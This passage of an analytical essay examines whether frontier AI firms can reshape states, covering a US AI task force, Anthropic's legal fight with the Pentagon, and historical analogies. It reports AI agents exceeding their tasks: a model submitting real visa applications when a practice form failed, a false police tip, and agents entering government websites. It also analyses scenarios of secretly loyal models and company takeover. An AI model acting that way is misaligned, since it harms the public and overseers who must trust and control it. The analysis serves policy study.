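Five days after the lunch, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. At that meeting it also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers, but it discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

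The task force was already dealing with an incident at Anthropic. The company had been testing whether a model could fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks the response may matter more than the applications. The White House said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing the process. The task force's leaders warned that reporting was "not optional", which VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, call a striking assertion of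 federal authority so soon after Trump had endorsed voluntary oversight.

A standing reporting line from private laboratories to the Pentagon would be a small structural change. No statute backs it yet, and the task force could dissolve before anyone learns whether the companies comply.

Nolan (2026) reported in August that the White House had privately reviewed a framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and would not publish it. Smaller laboratories objected, and one complaint was that Washington was devising a licensing regime. Representative Lori Trahan argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it. If the rules end up favoring the companies that were consulted, that would be regulatory capture.

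Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization. Clayton knows this model from Wall Street, having chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). American stockbrokers who deal with the public must register with FINRA, a private body that writes rules, examines its members and fines them. An AI equivalent with legal powers would move part of the state's work to the companies, which would count as reorganization. It would also be delegation, because the government would decide how much power the body kept, just as the SEC must approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

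Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 (now the AI Security Institute), and the European Commission opened an AI Office in 2024 to apply the AI Act to general-purpose models. Both offices exist because of a handful of companies, which is some evidence that AI firms can reorganize states. But governments also created offices for aviation and nuclear power, and they eventually do so for most industries that people fear.

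A change to the chain of command would be stronger evidence that AI firms can reorganize states. The day after the accord, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth addressed the armed forces, and the news site Defense One reported that he planned an "Autonomous Warfare Command". Cheap drones probably explain such a command at least as well as frontier AI models do. On the civilian side, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes the vice president praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, an approach that requires no new office.

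### Guests at the summit

AI executives joined the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, at their summit in Évian, France, in June 2026. Their attendance is weak evidence that companies now rank beside states, because G7 hosts invite guests every year, and Pope Francis spoke to the leaders about AI in 2024. The group has no treaty or permanent staff, and governments issue its declarations. Executives who attend can have valuable influence by persuading a prime minister informally, but they cannot vote or sign. The Hansa's position at Westphalia was worse, since the princes would not recognize it.

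The International Labour Organization is an example of what real reorganization would look like. Since 1919 each member country has sent two government delegates, one delegate for employers and one for workers, and all four vote separately. No body that deals with AI gives companies anything similar. The G7 came a little closer in October 2023, when it addressed a voluntary code of conduct directly to the organizations that develop advanced AI instead of to their governments. Denmark did reorganize its diplomatic service on a small scale in 2017, when it appointed an ambassador to the technology industry with an office in Silicon Valley. That was mainly a response to companies like Google, Apple and Facebook, years before ChatGPT.

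Governments dealt with each other on the issues with the highest stakes. During the Chinese president's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents.

### Shares for the public

Before its planned share sale, Anthropic pledged 5 percent of its shares to a new public benefit fund. VandeHei and Allen calculate that this stake would be worth $100 billion at a hypothetical valuation of $2 trillion, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment. With earlier pledges by founders and employees, roughly a fifth of the company's shares are meant for the public good. Musk replied that Anthropic should give shares directly to the public. He then promised every American child a share of SpaceX next year, at a cost of about $10.5 billion, but gave no details of how this would work.

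Sam Altman has floated the only one of these plans that would work through the state. OpenAI would give the US government 5 percent of its shares through a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund, which could pay the returns to citizens. The idea is preliminary and would probably need congressional approval. OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), so the stake would be worth around $70 billion. That is about $200 for each American, or roughly 1 percent of annual federal spending.

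Owning shares does not by itself change a government. The US government took about a tenth of the chip maker Intel in August 2025 and needed no new ministry to do so. Alaska, the model for Altman's fund, became much more dependent on its investments. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put part of the oil revenue into a permanent fund. The fund has paid residents a dividend since 1982, which politicians argue about every year, and its earnings now cover a large part of the state budget. If AI shares ever mattered that much to a national budget, ministers would have a strong reason to protect the company that issued them. British ministers had a similar reason to protect the East India Company once it was making yearly payments to the government.

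Private gifts can also change governments if the giver attaches conditions. Andrew Carnegie paid for nearly 1,700 American library buildings. He usually required the town to provide a site and spend a tenth of the grant on the library every year, so towns that had never had a library budget acquired one. Nobody has announced terms like that for Anthropic's fund, but a fund of $100 billion could set them.

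AI could also change public finance without anyone making a pledge or lobbying for it. About 85 percent of US federal revenue comes from income and payroll taxes, mostly on wages. If AI did a large share of the work that people are now paid for, governments would have to rebuild their revenue systems to tax something else. Such a change would fit Mann's idea of unanticipated consequences better than any of the pledges do, though for now it is a forecast.

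### Officers and donors

In June 2025, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, who had recently left OpenAI, became army lieutenant colonels in a unit called Detachment 201. They advise the army part-time, for about 120 hours a year. The army created the unit for them, but it is very small and sits inside the ordinary chain of command. In 1942 the army made William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, a lieutenant general to speed up war production. He far outranked all four, but his appointment did not transform the War Department.

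Appointments to civilian jobs probably matter more, and they are an example of what Pareto called the circulation of elites. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's four leaders, used to be managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and Michael was a senior executive at Uber.

The industry also spends heavily on elections, though rival firms want different laws. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can spend without limit as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its main backers are Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman and his wife, and it reported raising $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who want light national rules. Meta set aside about $65 million for state races. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that backs candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Together these come to about $210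 million, which is small next to the roughly $8.9 billion spent on federal races in the 2022 midterms but a lot for one industry to aim at a few races.

The results so far are mixed. In November 2025 Leading the Future picked Alex Bores as its first target because he had sponsored New York's AI safety bill. The governor still signed the bill the next month, but in a weaker form.

The industry's most serious attempt at structural change came in 2025, when several large companies supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which would have moved power from the states to Washington. Anthropic opposed the ban. The Senate struck it from a budget bill that July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the companies some of what they wanted without legislation.

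### Bremmer's technopolar order

In *The Technopolar Moment* (2021), Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued that the largest technology companies exercise a kind of sovereignty over digital space, because they set the rules there and governments often cannot. His main example was from the days after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, when Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump, who was still president, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network popular with his supporters. No court or agency had told them to. Bremmer expected companies to shape the world order as states do, some by serving their home government and others by trying to stay global or to replace the state. By 2025, in *The Technopolar Paradox*, he was more worried about technology companies and the American state fusing.

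Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, reaches a similar conclusion from international law. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) he argues that people who debate AI doom, or a race between America and China, overlook who gains and who decides. Power is passing to a few firms that rival states in influence, and he fears that a "digital oligarchy" will eclipse the international institutions of the twentieth century. International law has trouble constraining these firms because treaties bind states, which then have to make companies comply. If a government will not or cannot do so, other governments cannot easily do it instead.

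The usual answer is no, because companies lack the defining features of a state. Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations, replied to Bremmer in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) that states still control force, can tax and regulate companies, and have a claim on people's loyalty. Under the Montevideo Convention of 1933, a state needs a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. OpenAI has customers rather than a population, and its rented data centers are all in territory governed by states. The public didn't elect its directors, and it doesn't command a police force.

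These points are true, and they are a good reply to the claim that companies will replace states, but a weaker reply to the claim that companies can reorganize them. Medieval merchants and the papacy also had few soldiers, yet both changed how kings governed. Both had something that rulers wanted and could not easily produce for themselves. It is more useful to ask whether AI firms have something similar than whether they resemble states, though Bremmer and Walt both spend more time on the resemblance.

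### Cotra's argument, premise by premise

The best case that AI firms will have it comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk who worked for years at Open Philanthropy. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026), published in June, she argues roughly as follows:

1. Defence against AI requires AI.
2. A short lead between companies can become a very large one if AI starts to speed up AI research.
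3. A state could then depend on one company for its defence, and the company could use this against the state.

Her first premise is that people need AI to defend against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. AI can now find a huge range of flaws in important software, so developers need AI to find and patch them fast enough. She expects the same to happen with financial fraud, propaganda and armed drones, until every military depends wholly on AI to protect it from everyone else's AI.

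This argument is convincing for software but less so elsewhere. Police need cars, but they don't need the fastest ones, because they also have radios and roadblocks. Defenders likewise have access to their own source code, can disconnect critical systems, and can use paper ballots that no program can alter, so an older or cheaper model might be good enough for much of the work. Cotra could answer that this holds only while the attacker's AI is a little better than the defender's, so her argument depends heavily on her second premise.

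At present, she writes, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are within a few months of each other. Suppose two firms are three months apart and AI then makes research ten times faster. By the time the follower reaches the leader's starting point, the leader has made two and a half years' worth of progress at the old pace. The firms are still three months apart, but the difference in what their models can do is far larger.

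The number ten is the weak point of the argument. Researchers who work faster still need chips to run their experiments on, and nobody can multiply the supply of chips in three months, so progress may speed up much less than the researchers do. Followers can also hire the leader's staff, read what it publishes or train their own models on its models' answers. Cotra says only that the outcome she describes has a good chance of happening, and that it depends on how fast the takeoff is, which is the main thing AI forecasters disagree about.

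If both premises hold, she thinks we might have to rely "entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". The company could then train its AI to be loyal to the company or its chief executive and sell it to the police and the army, which would in effect staff the government with double agents. Or it could keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

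The second route has several obstacles. Weapons need factories, materials and test sites, which are hard to hide. A company that leases most of its hardware would have to plan a coup using equipment that others own. Its government might also act long before the gap opened. Linch, a commenter on the essay, thought it much more likely that the state would partly or fully nationalize AI companies, and that the executive branch would then control what frontier models are trained to do. The order that led Anthropic to switch off two models came a week after the essay appeared. Nationalization would also be a reorganization, with the state absorbing the company, and it has its own dangers because it would put the same AI under a president's control.

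The first route is harder to assess. Governments often depend on a single supplier without obeying it. The shipyard at Newport News, Virginia, builds all of America's aircraft carriers but cannot decide where they sail, because navy crews run them after delivery. An AI supplier, by contrast, shapes how its model behaves after delivery, and the customer may have no way to check. The Pentagon has already quarrelled with Anthropic over the terms for using Claude.

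Some early evidence suggests that governments cannot do the checking themselves. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026) reports that Washington increasingly depends on private companies to assess and control powerful AI, and Trump's remark about how hard it is to get into the models supports the same conclusion. This is still far from dependence on one company, because a government that distrusts Claude can ask Google or OpenAI for a second opinion. Cotra's argument only works if nobody can give a useful second opinion.

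She doubts the obvious remedy of keeping several companies level, because a tighter race leaves less time for safety work and nobody knows how to keep them level. She proposes two rules instead. A company must offer for sale any model that it uses internally. It must also train its models to obey the law, not the company, with controls that stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them otherwise. Both rules need a third party to verify compliance.

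A rule that models must be on sale would stop a company from hiding its lead, but it would also put the most dangerous models on the market sooner, which is awkward when companies hold models back because of what customers might do with them. It also wouldn't equalize much, since the developer could run far more copies than any customer could afford. Training models to obey the law raises the question of whose law, for a model sold in a hundred countries, and it gives more power to whoever writes the law. I would still expect it to be the more useful of the two, since

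 it deals directly with the danger of double agents. The accord's outside auditors could in principle do the verifying. But they will be checking each company's controls on behalf of its directors, and nothing in the four layers covers a model's secret loyalty to the person at the top.

### Railways and banks

Earlier industries had influence like this, and some of them changed the state. American railways are the closest match. Between 1850 and 1871 Congress gave them about 130 million acres of public land, an area nearly the size of France. The railways gave free passes to legislators and judges. Few AI companies have done anything as bold as what the railways did on November 18, 1883, when they replaced dozens of local times with a few standard zones because they needed a workable timetable. Most cities went along, and Congress did not put the zones into law until 1918.

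Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, more than fifty years after the first railways opened, mainly because farmers and merchants were angry about freight rates. It was the first federal agency of its kind and became the pattern for many others, so the railways pass the test of reorganization. The commission was weak at first, and in 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish it, because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". A sceptic could say the same of the White House accord. But in 1906 Congress gave the commission the power to set maximum rates, which made it much less favourable to the railways.

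Banking shows how dependence on a private firm can force a change much faster. The United States had had no central bank since 1836. When depositors rushed to withdraw their money in October 1907, the Treasury put $25 million into New York's banks, but the banker J. P. Morgan decided which institutions to save and pressed his fellow bankers to pay for it. Many who were grateful for the rescue did not want to need him again. In 1913 Congress set up the Federal Reserve, with a board in Washington that the president appoints and twelve regional banks. Commercial banks hold the shares of each regional bank and elect six of its nine directors. The government took over Morgan's role, but to do so it gave bankers a formal part in the new institution.

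Both cases make the absence of reorganization in 2026 weaker evidence than it looks, because ChatGPT is only four years old. They also make the fourth premise less remarkable. If railways and banks could reorganize a state, AI firms could do so simply as a very important industry. Any difference would have to lie in the work that AI can do, such as drafting an army's orders rather than transporting its soldiers. On the day of the accord Trump also unveiled America.gov, a chatbot that helps people find government services, and his secretary of state said that Americans might soon use it to apply for a first passport without visiting an office. This is a convenience that adds to the state's infrastructural power. AI would be more than a convenience if officials routinely acted on a model's judgment and could no longer do their work without it.

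The AI equivalent of the Panic of 1907 would be something like a cyberattack that the government could stop only with one company's model, on that company's terms. Nothing like that has happened yet, and Congress did not create the Federal Reserve until after the 1907 panic.

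## What states can still do to AI firms

Dario Amodei signed the White House accord four days after a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to treat his company as a national security risk. The dispute lasted most of 2026 and is the best test so far of what a government can do to a frontier AI firm that refuses its requests.

### From contract to blacklist

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of what followed and lists the facts that neither side disputes. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after vetting it for 18 months. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a version for national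 security users, and in July it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's rules for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding.

In the autumn of 2025 the department wanted Claude on its in-house AI platform and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. For three months Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary who would later design the process for reporting AI incidents. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably,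 and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He offered more than once to help the department switch suppliers.

The phrase "all lawful uses" is harmless if the law already forbids everything a government ought not to do with AI, and a supplier that wants further limits is then making policy for elected officials. But if the law lags behind, the phrase permits things that no legislature has debated. Congress had made no rule for AI surveillance, so the company tried to write one into a contract, and the department seems to have objected to a company writing the rule at least as much as to the rule itself. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei on February 24, 2026 that his concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department.

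*Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*, in Australia's The Strategist, makes the best short case for Hegseth's position. It argues that a democratic state answers to all its people and so has a legitimacy that no company can claim. It accepts that the military should decide how to use what it buys, at least with current technology, but doubts that governments can remain mere customers once AI is used throughout civil life.

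Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. Alternatively, he might treat the company as indispensable and get Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments like the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

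### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, and challenges to them go to different courts.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Defense procurement law, drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Risk it covers** | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate a product |
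| **Ruling** | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the government, 2 to 1 |
| **Effect** | Strikes down this designation, the ban across all agencies and the order to contractors | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The government then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticized it in the press.

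Lin held that this was retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic without first giving it a hearing, and that Hegseth had broken the procurement law. That law required him to determine that no milder measure would work, and nothing in the record showed which milder measures anyone had considered. She left the department free to buy its AI from any supplier it chooses.

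In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute objected that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer also filed a brief on the government's side in the Washington case.

The appeals court in Washington had already been more sympathetic to that view. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that the harm to Anthropic was financial and fairly contained, whereas a suspension would put judges in charge of how the military obtains AI during a war. The legal blog Notice & Comment points out that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but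 instead invoked an act it has rarely used.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the judges cited restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation abroad. Katsas concluded that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block work the contract allowed (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He imagined an overly constrained model shutting down and causing an important operation to fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*).

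On free speech, the majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company favored more regulation of AI. They also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. They wrote that it was up to the president and the secretary to balance the risks.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that she argued Anthropic did fall within the act's definition of a supply chain risk, but "did" is almost certainly a mistake for "did not", since the printed wording supports the majority. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing she attacked Hegseth's decision as going much too far, while Katsas and Rao focused on how unpredictable AI models are.

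The different wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement between the courts. A supplier that openly refuses two uses is hard to describe as a saboteur, but a company that trains its model to refuse things does shape the product, and "manipulate" is a loose word. The rest of the disagreement is about motive. Lin relied on public statements in which Hegseth and Trump called Anthropic arrogant and "woke". These are good evidence of anger, but a customer can be angry at a seller and still leave because of a contract term. Lin's argument is strongest against the order to contractors, because a wish to avoid Anthropic's terms cannot explain why a company that makes army boots should stop using Claude for its payroll.

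If an unpredictable model and a loss of trust are enough, as the majority reasons, the department can exclude almost any AI developer it quarrels with, since all their models are unpredictable. That gives the government much more leverage over these firms.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was still pending in mid-November. For now the Pentagon can exclude Claude from defense work, but other agencies can do business with Anthropic again, as can defense contractors in their civilian work.

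### Who needed whom

The contract itself gave the Pentagon little leverage over Anthropic. It was worth at most $100 million a year, about an eighth of one percent of Anthropic's revenue run rate in October 2026.

The order to contractors was far more dangerous. Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide much of Anthropic's computing power, and all three sell to the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's words would have forced each of them to choose between the Pentagon and a customer that owes it tens of billions of dollars. If they had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic could not have run Claude for long. Lin called the order a secondary boycott, and nothing in the procurement law allowed it. Anthropic's dependence on its suppliers therefore gives a government a way to close the company without acting against it directly, if the courts permit it.

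Anthropic could survive the label alone. The company says the label cost it billions of dollars in business, but it still grew very fast in the months that followed.

Some parts of the government depended on Claude much more than others. The federal personnel office blocked it on the day of Trump's announcement, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week, both apparently without much difficulty. The armed forces had integrated it more deeply. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the appeals court's statement that the Department of War had used Claude in connection with various military operations since 2024.

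The clearest case is Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps officers find and choose targets. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump's ban. Newsweek reported in November that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The system reportedly ran on Claude at the time, so the military may have begun the war using a product that the president had just ordered out of the government.

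Other officials kept dealing with the company too. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". In April, according to press reports Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, a new model Anthropic was supplying for cyber defense. Lin took this as a sign that nobody really feared sabotage. It also suggests that some agencies wanted the best available model enough to work around a presidential ban.

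None of this gave Anthropic command over military operations. Its limits on the armed forces existed only in writing. It cannot see the military's prompts or change an installed model, and outside testers and the department check each new version before anyone uses it. In June, according to The Next Web, Amodei did not know whether Claude had played any part in the American strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic could not remotely cut off the military's use of Claude, as Elon Musk could cut off Starlink for Ukraine's army.

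A developer's leverage over the military therefore comes mainly from its ability to withhold the next model. An installed copy of Claude keeps working if the company walks away, but within a year it would probably be well behind the models an adversary could rent. Rival suppliers reduce that leverage, as OpenAI showed within hours, but replacing Claude took time. On September 25, four weeks after Trump's six-month deadline, Huamani wrote that the ruling let the Pentagon continue removing it. The lawsuits may account for some of the delay.

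### Subpoenas, chips and building permits

The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two models is still the most forceful action the US government has taken against an AI developer. The government's other means of pressure have so far been slower.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The FTC has not yet imposed a penalty, but Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes in how the company designs its models.

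This can lead to a settlement like the one Facebook reached with the FTC in 2019, when it resolved privacy charges by paying $5 billion, creating an independent privacy committee on its board and accepting outside assessors for 20 years. The last two requirements are close to the White House accord's terms for AI companies, but Facebook faces penalties if it fails to comply. The FTC acted under a 1914 law, so it does not need Congress to pass a new one.

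The order to report security incidents came after several embarrassing ones. VandeHei and Allen recount that Anthropic's AI, besides filing visa forms, had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen 2026) had criticized the accord for leaving out public authorities. The October order brings in a public authority but so far includes no sanctions. It also relies on companies to notice what their own models do, and OpenAI did not notice the intrusions at the time.

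Control over chips affects foreign developers most. Chinese laboratories that cannot import Nvidia's best chips have rented them in data centers abroad. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required a licence for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained when the rule came out. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. It is too early to know how well the rule works. Washington has no authority over a Chinese laboratory and little over a data center in Malaysia, but it can affect both by deciding what Nvidia may sell and to whom.

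Local and state officials mostly control building permits and electricity. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted. Federal regulators also have some say over power. In November 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission refused to let Amazon draw more electricity directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and Amazon and the plant's owner later agreed on a larger supply that goes through the public grid. A company that one county turns away can usually build in another, or in Abu Dhabi, so these controls delay developers and raise their costs more than they stop them. Trump, however, signed an order in July 2025 to speed up federal permits for data centers.

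### A shorter leash in China

China's party-state has most of these tools and faces far fewer obstacles to using them. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the technology group Alibaba, criticized financial regulators in a speech. Days later they halted the share sale of his finance company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history at the time. Ma largely disappeared from public view, and he could not realistically have gone to court to claim that the government was punishing him for his opinions. Amodei, by contrast, criticized his government for months and won a ruling to that effect within half a year.

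The Chinese state also works from inside companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, along with one of its three board seats. That stake gives it more control than the 5 percent of OpenAI that Sam Altman has offered Washington would, because the investor's influence comes from the state behind it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had also told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

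Most recently, on October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that they would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempt technology that is already public. The exemption matters because many Chinese developers publish their models.

In Mann's terms, China combines high infrastructural power with much more despotic power than the United States has, so a developer there is unlikely to rival the state. But the government still needs its companies, because President Xi Jinping can summon their leaders but can't order them to catch up with OpenAI. After two years of crackdowns and slow growth, he invited leading entrepreneurs to a meeting in February 2025, and both Ma and DeepSeek's founder attended.

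### Forethought's 23 percent

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 of those 23 percentage points. Forethought, a research organization that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI, published the essay, whose author uses a pen name.

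Political leaders play a part in most of the estimated risk. The likeliest scenarios, in nonplus's view, are that an elected leader joins forces with a top AI company or that an authoritarian state pulls ahead of its democratic rivals in AI.

Both figures depend on two large assumptions. The first is that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century. The second is that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. If there is a 50% chance that both hold, both figures should be halved. The estimates are also mostly judgment, because they combine gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are themselves gut feelings about smaller questions. Breaking a question into parts can expose an inconsistency, but it adds no evidence, and nonplus gives wide ranges. The ordering of the routes is more informative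 than the figures.

The estimate for companies is low mainly because their own governments would notice a firm gaining too much power and could block it. Events in 2026 partly support this. Washington came close to cutting Anthropic off from its suppliers in February, and it shut off two models overnight in June. But in February it acted because Anthropic had refused to remove limits on the military's use of its models, not because the company was gathering power. A president who wanted an AI firm's help in taking control could use the same powers, and a firm that refused would know that a competitor was ready to sign. The dispute therefore supports the scenario in which a leader and a company take power together at least as much as it counts against a company taking power alone.

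States may also find it hard to notice that a company is becoming too powerful. Officials learned of the false police tip and the visa forms mainly because Anthropic disclosed them, and a company planning to overpower a state would disclose less.

### When the government cannot do without the firm

The main objection to Forethought's reasoning is that a government may have the means to stop a company but find the consequences of using them too damaging. Parliament could legally have let the East India Company fail in 1773, but rescued it instead. If militaries come to depend on AI as heavily as Cotra expects, a defense ministry could hardly shut down its supplier in a crisis.

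The dependence visible in 2026 is milder. The Pentagon needed time to remove Claude and wanted to keep using it in the meantime, but it never had to concede on the contract, because OpenAI and Google could take over much of the work. A government that depends on AI in general can still discipline any one firm as long as others sell something nearly as good. Its position would be much weaker if one developer pulled clearly ahead, or if the leading firms all insisted on the same terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, but only in their personal capacities, and their employers kept selling to the government.

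Financial ties create another kind of dependence, even when no firm is ahead of the others. If a government closed Anthropic for good, the losses would fall on the suppliers that count on its payments and on their lenders, including insurers and pension savers who have never used Claude. The June order avoided this problem because it lasted only a few weeks. Fines, inspections and conditions on contracts avoid it too, and a government would probably keep using them long after it became unwilling to shut a company down.

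## How earlier rises ended, and what that suggests for AI firms

Some rulers have destroyed networks they depended on and accepted the damage, but rises have also ended in other ways. A state can absorb a network in stages, as Parliament did with the East India Company, or nationalize it in a single act, suppress it, or break it up. A network can take over the state, as the Bolsheviks did. It can also lose to a better-organized rival, as the Hanseatic League did, or go bankrupt. Some networks had more than one ending. The Medici family, for example, took over Florence and later lost its bank.

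In four further cases a government deliberately set out to end or tame a network.

### The Templars, 1307 to 1312

The Knights Templar began around 1120 as a few knights who guarded pilgrims on the road to Jerusalem. Donors gave them manors and villages across Europe to pay for war in the Holy Land, and popes freed them from taxes and from every authority except the pope's. They had fortified houses in many countries and also became bankers. They ran much of the French king's treasury from their house in Paris, where Philip IV sheltered from a riot in 1306. By then the crusaders had lost their last footholds in Syria, so the order had wealth and privileges but no war to fight.

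Philip was heavily in debt, and he had already seized the property of Italian bankers and of France's Jews. On September 14, 1307, he secretly ordered his officials to arrest the Templars, and they did so throughout France at dawn on October 13. The Templars answered only to the pope, but inquisitors had special powers over suspected heresy even in such orders. The king's lawyers therefore accused the Templars of denying Christ, spitting on the cross and worshipping an idol. Interrogators used torture, and nearly all of the 138 prisoners who testified in Paris that autumn confessed to at least one of the charges.

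Pope Clement V was angry, but within six weeks he ordered every Christian king to arrest the Templars. When he later let the order defend itself, hundreds of members came forward. In May 1310 the archbishop of Sens, whose brother was one of Philip's ministers, had 54 of them burned outside Paris, and the defence collapsed. Clement dissolved the order in 1312 without convicting it. He gave its property to the Hospitallers, another military order, who had to pay Philip a large settlement.

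The Templars had soldiers, but only about a tenth of the members were knights, and most of the fighting men were in Cyprus. The brothers in France mostly ran farms.

### The Jesuits, 1759 to 1814

The Jesuits, a Catholic order that the pope approved in 1540, ran several hundred schools and supplied many Catholic kings with confessors. Like the Templars, the Jesuits answered to Rome, which annoyed ministers who were trying to centralize their states.

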